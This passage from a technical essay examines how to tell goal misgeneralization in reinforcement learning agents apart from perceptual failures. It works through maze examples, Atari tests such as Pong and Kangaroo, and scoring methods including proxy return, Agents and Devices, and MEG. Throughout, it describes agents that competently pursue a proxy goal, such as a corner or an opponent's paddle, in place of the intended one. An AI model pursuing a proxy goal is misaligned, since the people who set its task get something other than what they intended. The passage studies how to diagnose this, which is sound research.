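Suppose a mouse has learned to reach cheese, and an experimenter tests it in mazes that look different. Four visual problems could keep it from reaching the cheese efficiently, and each affects its path and final position differently.

| Problem | Path efficiency | Final position |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse doesn't detect the cheese | Low for the cheese, but sometimes high for a familiar place such as the corner | Unrelated to where the cheese is |
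| The mouse misreads the whole scene | Low for every target, in mazes that require turns | Scattered, or against the same wall every time |
| An irrelevant object disrupts its movement | Lower for the cheese, mainly when the object is near the route | At the cheese, or stuck near the object |
| An irrelevant object attracts it | High for the object and low for the cheese | At the object, wherever the experimenter puts it |

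A mouse that can't detect the cheese can still see the walls. It may search the maze, as some agents probably did when shrinking the image hid the yellow line, or it may take an efficient path to the corner where the cheese used to be. An observer could easily mistake the second behavior for pursuit of a proxy goal.

A mouse that misreads the whole scene can also seem to pursue a goal. If it responds to every misread image with the same action, it will always end up against the same wall, at least in mazes that don't require turns.

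Attraction to an irrelevant object is the hardest of these problems to tell from goal misgeneralization, since the agent goes efficiently to the wrong thing. It may have mistaken the object for its goal, as the keys-and-chests agent apparently did with the key icons. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test for such cases that adds a second ball, which earns nothing, to the video game Pong. In each of 100 trials, a trained agent could reach either ball but not both, and the researchers counted its choices. They also swapped the balls' colors as a control. If an agent's preference moves with the color, the agent is identifying the balls by color and may be mistaking the worthless ball for the rewarded one.

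### Benchmarks that change only the image

Researchers studied visual failures for years without asking which goal the agent was pursuing. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues described agents that connect reward with image features irrelevant to the task. To isolate the problem, they kept an environment's rules fixed and varied only the observations. For a simple control problem with a single decision, they proved that standard training from a random starting point must leave a gap between training and test performance.

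*The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) turned such changes into a benchmark. Its agents control simulated bodies from camera images while videos play in the background, the body changes color and the camera moves. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) uses it to test agents on background videos they had not seen in training. One standard method averaged 270 points across six tasks and scored 249 ± 271 on the walking task. With a spread that wide, agents in some runs may have learned to walk while others hardly moved, but the score doesn't show what the agents did in the failed runs.

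Newer tests isolate individual visual changes. *VIGOR* (2026) separately tests seven kinds of change on control tasks, including changes to the body's color, the background's color and the background video. *StarWM* (2026) plays a background video either in order or with its frames shuffled. Both versions contain the same clutter, but only the ordered one has continuous motion, so an agent that fails only with the ordered video is probably responding to the motion.

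In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built a platform game in which they can change the background, the character's appearance, the lighting and other visual features without changing the rules or rewards. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, and compared 34 pairs of training and test settings. New backgrounds and filters over the whole image often made the agents fail completely, while changes to the character's appearance did much less harm.

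They also give an exact account of what a visual change does. Let s be the true state of the game, o the image the agent receives and ξ the visual settings. The game shows image o with probability O_ξ(o | s), and the agent then takes action a with probability π(a | o). Adding up over all possible images gives the agent's behavior in terms of the true state:

π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) × O_ξ(o | s).

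Suppose the background is blue or green equally often. In some state, the agent jumps with probability 0.9 when the background is blue and 0.3 when it is green, so overall it jumps in that state with probability 0.6. If the test levels have only green backgrounds, the probability falls to 0.3, even though the agent's network hasn't changed.

Cherepanov and colleagues prove that an agent without memory, under visual settings ξ, earns the same return as a policy π_ξ acting directly on the true state. Changing the background is therefore equivalent to keeping the game fixed and replacing the agent's policy. The new policy may be clumsy, or it may go efficiently to the wrong place. The theorem doesn't determine which, so behavior under a single visual setting can't show whether the agent has a different goal or a problem with its vision.

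Under several changes in *KAGE-Bench*, the agent kept moving forward but no longer completed the task. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore recommend measuring distance, progress and success as well as return. But forward motion alone is weak evidence of skill in this benchmark, as it was in CoinRun.

Paired images could show where an agent's vision goes wrong. *Segment to Focus* (2026) renders every state of a recorded run twice, once with a clean background and once with distractors, keeping the body's position and the camera angle the same. The study uses these pairs to compare learning methods, but an experimenter could also show both images to a trained agent and compare its choices. If the choices differ mainly when the goal object is in view, the distractors are probably making it harder for the agent to detect the object. If the choices differ almost everywhere, the agent is probably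 misreading the scene.

### Atari games with small changes

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) alters Atari games by overwriting values in their memory as they run, which can recolor, freeze or remove objects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used a larger set of changes to test agents trained only on the original games. The table gives some of its scores, before and after each change, for agents trained with DQN, PPO and IMPALA. Each score is an average over the middle half of the results, which reduces the influence of unusual episodes.

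| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: all blocks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| River Raid: game has different colors | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 |
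| Space Invaders: shields are three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

To check that the changes didn't make the games harder, Blüml and colleagues also tested about 130 people on 15 games. Each person practiced one game, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the games. Because everyone played that version last, extra practice may explain part of the improvement. Still, the results make it unlikely that greater difficulty caused the agents' losses.

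Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned "misaligned" policies, which choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. That description covers several different failures. In Breakout, the player scores by bouncing a ball off a paddle into a wall of blocks. Recoloring the blocks hardly affected the PPO agent, but recoloring the paddle and ball reduced its score from 391 to 4. The PPO agents received gray images, so they saw the new color only as a change in brightness. Most likely, the agent could no longer follow the ball or its paddle, which would be a perceptual failure.

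Results from another agent in the study support this explanation. The agent learned from masks that show where objects are but not their color. It scored 259 before the change and 256 after it, so the game remains just as playable for an agent that can locate the objects.

In Space Invaders, a DQN agent lost almost 90% of its score when the shields were shifted slightly, while a PPO agent lost less than 20%. The researchers note that people often don't notice the shift. The scores don't show whether the DQN agent moved badly, aimed badly or relied on the shields' exact position for timing.

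In the game Kangaroo, an agent's priorities can look like a problem with its vision. The player, a mother kangaroo, must climb to her captive joey while monkeys attack her. With the monkeys and coconuts removed, the climb is safe, but agents scored almost nothing, as if they could no longer make sense of the scene. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents in this game tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earns more points than climbing. An agent that has learned only to punch monkeys will score nothing when there are none, even if it sees perfectly well.

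Putting back one monkey would help separate these explanations, because an agent that can still see should go and punch it. Even if it does, this wouldn't be a clear case of goal misgeneralization, since the reward in training favored punching. The safe version is also hard to learn. In the *HackAtari* experiments, PPO agents trained on it still scored 0, while people averaged 12,200 points.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

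In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball's height, with a small delay. In the concept-bottleneck study, Delfosse and colleagues found a correlation of more than 99% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. They had trained an agent whose policy they could read as a decision tree, and the tree showed that the agent positioned its paddle by the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been a more reliable guide.

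Making the opponent invisible while letting it continue to play reduced both the readable agents and ordinary neural-network agents to the level of random play. The *HackAtari* experiments used the other test, in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball, so its position no longer shows where the ball is going. The PPO agent's average result fell from 16.0 to −12.6. Agents trained on the altered game reached 18.1, so it is winnable.

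The agent had not lost all of its skill. A random agent scored −20.1 in the altered game, so on a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for the agents trained on that game, the original agent scores

(−12.6 + 20.1) / (18.1 + 20.1) ≈ 0.20.

It also did about as well as the human testers, who averaged −12.2 in the altered game. Unlike the agent, they had played no better in the original, where they averaged −13.7.

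Delfosse and colleagues describe the agent's failure against a stationary opponent as goal misgeneralization, with following the opponent's paddle as the proxy goal. But the agent may have the intended goal, winning points, and rely on the opponent's paddle, a poor cue, to locate the ball. It would then misjudge where the ball is when the opponent is stationary, which is a perceptual failure.

The agent's success in ordinary Pong favors the second explanation. Staying level with the opponent would help the agent return the ball, but to win by 16 points it also has to hit shots that the opponent misses, which staying level doesn't explain. The test with the invisible opponent doesn't settle the matter, because an agent would fail it whether it follows the paddle for its own sake or knows no other way to locate the ball.

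Recording the paddles' positions in ordinary games would provide better evidence. An agent whose goal is to stay level with the opponent should do so even while the ball is moving away. If it stays level only when the ball approaches, it is probably using the opponent as a cue. Staying level all the time would fit either explanation, since the agent might just be getting into position early.

Delfosse and colleagues also trained readable agents without any information about the opponent. They learned to play both ordinary Pong and the version with an invisible opponent, so information about the ball is enough to play well. But because these were new agents, their success isn't evidence of what goal the original agents had. The distinction may matter little to a designer here, because either problem can be fixed by removing the opponent from the agent's input or by training the agent against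 opponents that don't always follow the ball.

### Changing the background and the goal object separately

Many new environments change both the scene's appearance and the goal object's position, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a failure. DistShift had the same problem because the goal and the lava moved together. A crossed design tests each change alone and then both together.

Suppose a mouse is trained in gray mazes where the cheese is always in the top-left corner. The experimenter chooses a set of wall layouts and makes four versions of each: the original, one with a new background, one with the cheese moved, and one with both changes. In the original, the mouse reaches the cheese in the corner whatever it has learned. The table shows where it should end up in the other three versions.

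| Explanation | New background only | Cheese moved only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seeks the cheese and sees well | Corner, where the cheese is | Cheese | Cheese |
| It seeks the corner and sees well | Corner | Corner | Corner |
| It seeks the cheese but misreads the new background | Lost or stuck | Cheese | Lost or stuck |
| It seeks the corner but misreads the new background | Lost or stuck | Corner | Lost or stuck |
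| It can't detect the cheese against the new background, and goes to the corner when it sees no cheese | Corner | Cheese | Corner |
| Cheese in an unfamiliar place disrupts its movement | Corner | Stuck, perhaps near the cheese | Stuck, perhaps near the cheese |
| It seeks the cheese, but an object in the new background attracts it | The object | Cheese | The object |

The levels with only a new background serve as control levels, and those with only the cheese moved are the usual distinguishing levels.

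The mouse that goes to the corner when it sees no cheese shows why the separate tests matter. An experimenter who used only the levels with both changes would see it walk efficiently to the corner and probably conclude that the corner was its goal. Suppose it reaches the cheese in 98% of the original levels, 95% of those with a new background, 90% of those with the cheese moved and 20% of those with both changes. On its own, the new background lowers the success rate by 3 percentage points, and moving the cheese lowers it by 8. If the two losses added up, the mouse would reach the cheese in 87% of the levels with both changes. The further drop of 67 points comes from the combination, in which the mouse can't see the cheese and going to the corner no longer takes it there.

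In the levels with both changes, the mouse competently heads for the corner, so Langosco and colleagues' definition would count this as goal misgeneralization. But the crossed design shows that the cause is visual, which that label doesn't convey. Making the cheese easier to see would fix the problem.

A single new background could be the same color as the cheese, so the experimenter should use several, including some that make the cheese stand out. A similar experiment is possible in Pong. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds et al., 2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can combine changes freely, and the options for Pong include a new background color and an opponent that stands still after returning the ball. PPO agents trained on 15 unaltered games mostly scored lower on altered versions. Training an agent from images for 100 million steps takes less than an hour, so it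 is practical to repeat a crossed test with many seeds.

Some cases remain ambiguous even with this design. If the mouse gets lost whenever the background is new, its behavior in those levels doesn't reveal what it seeks. The levels with the old background show which goal it pursues when its vision works, but further training to repair its vision might change that goal too.

If the cheese is red instead of yellow and the mouse walks past it, the mouse may not detect the cheese, or it may detect it but seek only yellow things. If the mouse takes a different path when the cheese is invisible, it must be detecting something about the red cheese. If it takes the same path, both explanations remain possible.

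## Scoring behavior under alternative reward functions

An experimenter can score an agent's recorded behavior under any reward function, including one not used in training. The proxy return is the total reward a trajectory would have earned if the proxy goal had been rewarded. Comparing it with the return under the intended goal helps diagnose a failure in the same way as comparing path efficiency for the two targets.

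Other methods use every move the agent made instead of only the rewards it would have earned. They also compare each candidate goal with explanations that involve no goal.

### Proxy return

In the ten invented mazes that illustrated path efficiency, the mouse reached the corner nine times and the cheese twice. With a reward of 1 for each first arrival and no discounting, its average return is 0.2 under the intended goal (cheese) and 0.9 under the proxy goal (corner).

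Abdel Sadek and colleagues used proxy returns to check that their grid-world agents could still navigate the distinguishing levels. The proxy reward was 1 the first time the mouse reached the corner or, in the dish environment, for reaching the dish. No agent trained on these rewards.

The rules of the mazes partly explain why the agents' proxy return rose as their intended return fell. In the dish environment, reaching either the cheese or the dish ends the episode, so an agent that always gets the cheese earns no proxy return. The sum of the two returns is more informative than the proxy return alone. Because later rewards are discounted only slightly (γ = 0.999), the sum is close to the share of episodes in which the mouse reached either object. An agent with an intended return of 0.2 and a proxy return of 0.7 reached one of them about 90% of the time. An agent with returns of 0.2 and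 0.1 reached neither about 70% of the time, so the proxy goal doesn't explain most of its failures.

Proxy return also has to be compared with the highest return an agent could achieve. In the corner maze, the program that generates distinguishing levels puts a wall on each square with probability 25%, apparently including the corner itself. When the corner is open, walls elsewhere cut the mouse off from it about 18% of the time. Even a mouse that reached the corner whenever it could would average about 0.75 × 0.82, or roughly 0.6. An experimenter who assumed a maximum of 1 would underestimate that mouse's skill.

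Some proxy goals have no obvious reward function. In keys and chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, but η could be any number between 0 and 1. For their tests, they instead reported the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. The distinguishing levels have only three chests, so a mouse with more than three keys has probably prioritized keys too much. A random baseline would help, because a mouse that wanders among ten keys and three chests will also pick up keys it can't use.

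The size of a return means little by itself, since doubling the reward for the corner doubles the proxy return without changing behavior. To compare goals, the experimenter can rescale each return so that a random agent scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, much like the affinity scale in Tree Gridworld.

Even a rescaled return barely reflects how the agent reached its target. With γ = 0.999, a mouse that walks straight to the corner in 15 steps earns about 0.99, and one that reaches it by chance after 100 steps earns about 0.91. It is much easier to tell these two mice apart by their individual moves.

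### The likelihood of each move

The likelihood of a path is the probability that an explanation assigns to the moves the agent made. Suppose a mouse makes ten moves in a maze, each in one of four directions. At every step, one move is best for reaching the corner and one is best for reaching the cheese, and sometimes these are the same move. Nine of the mouse's moves are best for the corner, and five are best for the cheese.

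If a mouse with a goal takes the best move with probability 0.85 and each of the other three with probability 0.05, the likelihood of its path is the product of the probabilities of its ten moves. With the corner as the goal, this is 0.85⁹ × 0.05.

| Explanation | Moves that fit | Likelihood | −log(likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the corner | 9 of 10 | 0.012 | 4.5 |
| Seeks the cheese | 5 of 10 | 0.00000014 | 15.8 |
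| Moves at random | – | 0.00000095 | 13.9 |

The last column uses natural logarithms, which make very small probabilities easier to compare. Lower numbers mean better explanations, and a difference of 1 means the path is about 2.7 times as likely under the better explanation.

The corner goal makes this path about 12,000 times as likely as random movement does, and about 84,000 times as likely as the cheese goal does. Nine of the ten moves suit the corner goal and five suit the cheese goal, so at least four suit both. Those moves don't help to choose between the goals, because they have a probability of 0.85 under either one. Only moves that suit one goal and not the other provide evidence for choosing between them, so this method needs distinguishing levels as much as any other.

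Cheese-seeking explains the path less well than random movement, even though five correct moves out of ten is twice what chance would produce, because we assumed that a mouse with a goal takes the best move 85% of the time. If a cheese-seeking mouse took the best move only half the time, the likelihood of this path would be 0.0000040, about four times the random figure. The assumed level of skill can therefore determine whether weak pursuit of a goal counts as pursuit.

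These calculations also assume that the mouse can see the whole maze. A low likelihood for the intended goal doesn't show whether the mouse ignored the goal object or failed to see it, so the calculations can't replace tests of what the mouse sees.

### Agents and devices

Random movement is a weak alternative to a goal as an explanation of behavior, because behavior can be orderly without being aimed at anything. A toy car that turns left whenever it hits a wall is easy to predict, but it has no destination. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) worked out how to compare mechanical explanations with goal-based ones. They drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires.

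In their terms, a *device* is a rule that links inputs directly to outputs, and an *agent* is a system described by the reward it maximizes. The same system can be described both ways, and the question is which description predicts its behavior better relative to the description's complexity. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". The neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because it played well even without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its parameters. Calling it an agent in this sense implies nothing about whether it plans.

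The method considers many possible goals and many possible devices and takes a weighted average within each group. Let τ be the trajectory, R a reward function and d a device. In the notation that Langosco and colleagues later used, the averages are

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d).

The weights η are prior probabilities, which state how plausible each goal or device is before anyone sees the behavior. If agents and devices are equally plausible at the start, the probability that an agent produced the trajectory is

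p(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

To avoid having to assume a level of skill, Orseau and colleagues average over all of them. If exactly one of four moves is best at each step, and k of T moves are best for some goal, the likelihood for that goal becomes

(1/3)^(T−k) / ((T + 1) × C(T, k)),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of T. For the ten-move path, this gives 0.0030 for the corner and 0.0000015 for the cheese. The corner is still about 2,000 times better than the cheese, and the cheese is now slightly better than random movement.

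Their devices respond only to the type of square in front of them and the direction of their last move. With six types of square and four directions, there are 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible rules. The device average in effect learns from the trajectory. The first time a situation occurs, each move has probability 1/4. If the system goes left, the probability of left in the same situation rises to 2/5, and if it goes left again, to 3/6, so a system that always reacts in the same way soon becomes predictable.

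Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a maze with four colored balloons, each a possible goal. The scores are negative log likelihoods.

| Behavior | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
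| Turns when it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The inefficient route to a balloon shows that a system can count as an agent without being very competent. The wall-following triangle resembles Marton's decision-tree agent in DistShift, which kept an empty square on its left. Like the triangle, Marton's agent is probably better explained as a device, which is another reason to doubt that it was competently pursuing a goal.

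The random moves show a weakness in the label "device". A model that gives every move a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × log 4, or 138.6, which is better than both scores in the table. Neither a goal nor a fixed reaction explains these moves, but the method compares only those two explanations and gives the device explanation a probability of 92%. Adding random movement as a separate explanation would prevent this.

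### Goal misgeneralization as a formal definition

Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition on this method. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average over its trajectories there. In other words, the agent is failing, but a goal explains its behavior better than a set of reactions does. The experimenter can then estimate which goal it is from

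η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R).

The definition doesn't require the estimated goal to differ from the intended one. Suppose the triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon had been trained to reach that balloon, and the episode ended after 60 steps. Its reward would be zero and the agent explanation would probably still fit better, so the definition would count a slow but correctly aimed agent as a case of goal misgeneralization. Their informal definition, in which the agent appears to optimize a different reward, excludes this case. An experimenter can also exclude it by checking that the estimated goal differs from the intended one.

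To test the formal definition, they used a grid of 20 by 20 squares and four types of trajectory:

- In-distribution: the path starts at a random square and takes the shortest route to the usual goal square.
- Goal misgeneralization: the goal has moved, but the path takes the shortest route to its old location.
- Capability failure: the path starts at a random square and moves at random for 50 steps. If it happens to cross the route from the usual start to the goal, it follows that route to the end.
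- Robust: the goal has moved, and the path takes the shortest route to its new location.

Every accessible square was a possible goal, and all had the same prior probability.

| Type of trajectory | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | p(agent \| τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

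The method classified all four types as expected. It gave both the misgeneralizing and the robust paths a probability of 0.9999 because it detects whether a path has a goal, not whether that goal is the right one. Low reward on the intended goal distinguishes the misgeneralizing paths from the robust ones.

Langosco and colleagues scripted these trajectories rather than taking them from trained agents, and the scripts make the task easy. The scripted misgeneralizing agent goes to the old goal without a wrong step, and the incapable one moves at random unless it happens upon the familiar route. The results show that the formula gives sensible answers in clear cases, but they don't show how well it would classify a trained agent that navigates clumsily or gets stuck in a consistent way. The researchers diagnosed their CoinRun and maze agents without calculating these mixtures.

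The margin for the incapable path is also narrow. Guessing each of 50 moves at random gives a score of 69.3, almost the same as the device explanation's 69. The device explanation captured hardly any pattern, and it scored better mainly because the agent explanation was slightly worse than guessing.

Orderly incompetence would be a harder test. Suppose a mouse is stuck and bumps into the same wall until time runs out. If every square is a possible goal, and the reward continues for as long as the mouse stays on the goal square, its behavior perfectly fits the goal of staying where it is. It also fits a device that always tries to move up. The moves fit both explanations equally well, so the result depends on the prior probabilities.

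Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. They mention that training agents on a given reward and recording their trajectories would be a more realistic way to estimate what an agent with that goal would do. This would account for the mistakes that trained networks typically make, but it would require new training runs for every candidate goal.

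### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives each candidate goal a score instead of classifying a system as an agent or a device. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better the goal predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does.

For each possible level of success at a goal, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This keeps the model from assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and how well it does. In grid worlds and similar environments, these policies have the form

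π_β(a | s) = exp(β × Q_β(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β × Q_β(s, a′)).

Q_β(s, a) is roughly the reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, adjusted for the randomness of its later actions. The number β represents skill. At β = 0, the policy chooses at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best action. The MEG of a policy π for a goal U is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/|A|) ) ],

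where |A| is the number of available actions and E_π is the average over the agent's own behavior. The experimenter adjusts β until the model predicts the agent as well as possible, then subtracts the score for guessing.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that makes one choice between left and right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also does so 80% of the time. The model's average log probability for the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

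Unlike proxy return, this measure doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. If the reward for cheese doubles, the best β halves and the score stays the same. A goal that the agent can't influence always scores zero, so the agent gets no credit for cheese that appears or disappears regardless of what it does.

An agent that always chooses the worst action for a goal scores as high as one that always chooses the best. This makes sense because doing far worse than random can also be evidence of skill, but it means a high score could reflect either pursuit or avoidance of the goal. To distinguish the two, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than a random one.

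A small positive score is weak evidence of a goal. In the ten-move example, when the experimenter fits the mouse's skill separately for each goal, the improvement over guessing is 9.5 for the corner and 1.4 for the cheese. The cheese would get a positive score even if the mouse never noticed it, because some moves toward the corner also led toward the cheese. As with accidental contacts, the experimenter can measure this effect by making the cheese invisible and scoring the mouse again.

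MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner and must reach the top-right corner without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. At each step, there is a 30% chance that wind pushes the agent one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The reward is +10 for the goal, −10 for each cliff square and −1 for every other square.

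One experiment took a policy that acts well and made it choose at random in a growing share of steps, from 10% to 90%. Its score for the true reward fell toward zero. A small neural network was also used to search for the reward function that gave the policy the highest score, and that score fell too. A mostly random policy therefore didn't look strongly directed at any goal, even one the search had chosen to fit it.

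Another experiment enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and tested the best policy for each version. The score for the true reward fell as the goal became easier, because more policies do well at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score for the best reward function the search found stayed higher. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a reward for only those squares predicted its moves better than the true reward did.

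The policy was optimal for the intended reward, yet a different reward function explained its behavior better. Finding such a reward function therefore isn't enough to diagnose goal misgeneralization. The experimenter also has to test the agent where the two rewards require different behavior, for example by blocking the nearest goal squares.

Neither experiment tested a trained network in a new environment, so there is no direct evidence yet that MEG can separate goal misgeneralization from capability failure in the agents people worry about. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the score depends on where the agent spends its time. Two nearly identical policies can score very differently if their first moves take them to different parts of a maze. Calculating MEG also requires running other policies in the environment, which may be impractical if the environment is large. An experimenter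 can often calculate proxy return from recordings alone.

### Many rewards fit the same behavior

The main objection to all these methods is that behavior never uniquely determines a reward function. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer a reward from observed behavior, call this unidentifiability. Langosco and colleagues relate goal misgeneralization to a distinction Amin and Singh drew in 2016.

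Representational unidentifiability occurs when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. A mouse that gets a reward of 1 for reaching the corner and a mouse that gets 10 should behave identically in every maze, so no experiment can tell these rewards apart. This is harmless when diagnosing a failure, because both rewards lead to the same mistakes.

Experimental unidentifiability occurs when the observed behavior is optimal for two rewards that would require different behavior elsewhere. This happens in training when the cheese is always in the corner, because going to the corner is optimal whether the reward is for reaching the cheese or the corner. Adding more levels of this kind doesn't help, but adding levels where the two rewards require different behavior does. Diagnosis is therefore still possible, but the experimenter has to choose the test levels carefully.

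A mouse that always makes the worst move for reaching the cheese might be competently avoiding it, or might want it and be wrong every time. If the model allows for perfectly mistaken agents, the behavior is equally likely under both explanations. In practice, experimenters assume that agents are at least somewhat good at pursuing their goals, rather than inferring this from the behavior. Control levels give the assumption some support, because if the mouse reaches cheese efficiently in familiar mazes, systematic error in a new one needs a special explanation, such as an image that reverses left and right.

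It is also hard to tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal or an intermediate step toward it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a target only through some intermediate variable, its MEG for that variable is at least as high as its MEG for the target, provided MEG is calculated over every possible reward function for each variable. For example, if a mouse can influence whether it gets cheese only through its position a few steps earlier, it will appear at least as strongly directed at that position as at the cheese. A high MEG for the position therefore doesn't show that the mouse values being there for its own sake.

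### The experimenter chooses the candidates

Scoring can compare only the explanations the experimenter has listed. Suppose the experimenter in the ten-move example had not thought of the corner as a possible goal and had compared only cheese-seeking with random movement. With skill fixed at 0.85, random movement would have fitted better, and the experimenter would have diagnosed a capability failure. Averaging over all skill levels would instead have given cheese-seeking a probability of 61%, and the mouse would have looked like a poor cheese-seeker. Both conclusions would be wrong if the mouse was heading for the corner.

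One of the tests by Orseau and colleagues shows the same effect. The triangle headed for one balloon and then for another. The agent explanation scored 30.3 if the model allowed agents to change goals and 92.1 if it didn't, compared with 64.5 for the device explanation (lower is better). Whether the trajectory looked like an agent's or a device's therefore depended on which agents the model included.

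A longer list of candidate goals is less likely to leave out the real one but more likely to include one that fits by accident. At the extreme, a reward function could give the mouse 1 point for every move it made and nothing for any other. Under this reward, the mouse's whole path has a likelihood of 1, whatever the mouse did. MacDermott and colleagues note that if a reward can depend directly on an agent's actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap illustrates the same problem.

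One remedy is to make the reward depend only on results, such as where the mouse is, and not on the agent's actions. Another is to give complicated reward functions a lower prior probability. Orseau and colleagues describe a version of their method in which a reward function that takes ℓ bits to describe gets the weight 2^(−ℓ).

In the ten-move example, this penalty exactly cancels the advantage of the made-to-measure reward. Specifying one of four moves takes 2 bits, so listing ten moves takes 20 bits and gives a weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.00000095. Multiplying this weight by the likelihood of 1 gives the same score as random movement. Naming one square on a 13-by-13 grid takes only about 7.4 bits, so the corner goal still scores about 70 times higher than random movement after its penalty.

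The penalty is less objective than it appears, because the length of a description depends on the language. The device explanation gets a smaller penalty if the programming language has a short command for "turn left at walls", and the agent explanation does if it has one for "nearest corner". Orseau and colleagues run into a related problem because the experimenter specifies only a goal and the method works out the best moves, so planning adds nothing to the agent's description length. With a prior that also penalizes devices for their computing time, nearly everything could look like an agent. They suggest doubling the description length of rewards to compensate, which shows how much the balance between the two explanations depends on judgment.

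### Predictions for held-out levels

The best answer to these objections is to list the candidate explanations before the test and judge them by how well they predict behavior in levels not used to choose or adjust them. The list should include the intended goal, the suspected proxy goals, random movement and a few simple programs, such as one that always moves toward the top left.

A reward function that only lists the mouse's past moves predicts its moves in a new maze no better than guessing. Testing in new mazes also exposes goals that fitted the original path by luck. Suppose the experimenter estimates the mouse's skill from the ten-move path as 0.9 for the corner goal and 0.5 for the cheese goal. The experimenter then records 20 moves in new mazes, at points where the two goals require different moves. The mouse makes the best move for the corner 17 times, the best move for the cheese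 twice and another move once.

| Explanation | −log(likelihood) for the first 10 moves | −log(likelihood) for the 20 new moves |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the corner | 4.3 | 12.0 |
| Seeks the cheese | 12.4 | 33.6 |
| Moves at random | 13.9 | 27.7 |

The cheese goal seemed to explain the original path slightly better than random movement did, but it does worse in the new mazes. The corner goal still predicts most of the moves. Brown and Young's preference scores passed this type of test by predicting choices between pairs of objects that hadn't contributed to the scores.

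New levels are useful only if they vary features that might distinguish the candidate goals. If every maze has its exit in the top-left corner, adding more held-out mazes can't separate "go to the corner" from "go to the exit". MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a real goal should predict behavior across many changes to the environment, while a spurious one predicts it only where the two goals coincide. They left developing such a test to future work.

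If no goal on the list predicts the new moves better than the simple devices do, a capability failure becomes more likely, but an unlisted goal remains possible. The experimenter can look through the recordings for another candidate goal, as long as there are more new levels to test it on.

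## Telling one proxy goal from another

Even after tests show that an agent is competent and isn't pursuing the intended goal, several proxy goals may still fit its behavior. To tell two of them apart, an experimenter needs a level where an agent pursuing one would behave differently from an agent pursuing the other.

### A wall the agent can walk through

The coin was always beside the end wall in training, so the CoinRun agent could have been heading for the wall or just going right. An ordinary test level can't separate these goals, because the solid wall stops an agent that is going right, leaving it in the same place as one heading for the wall.

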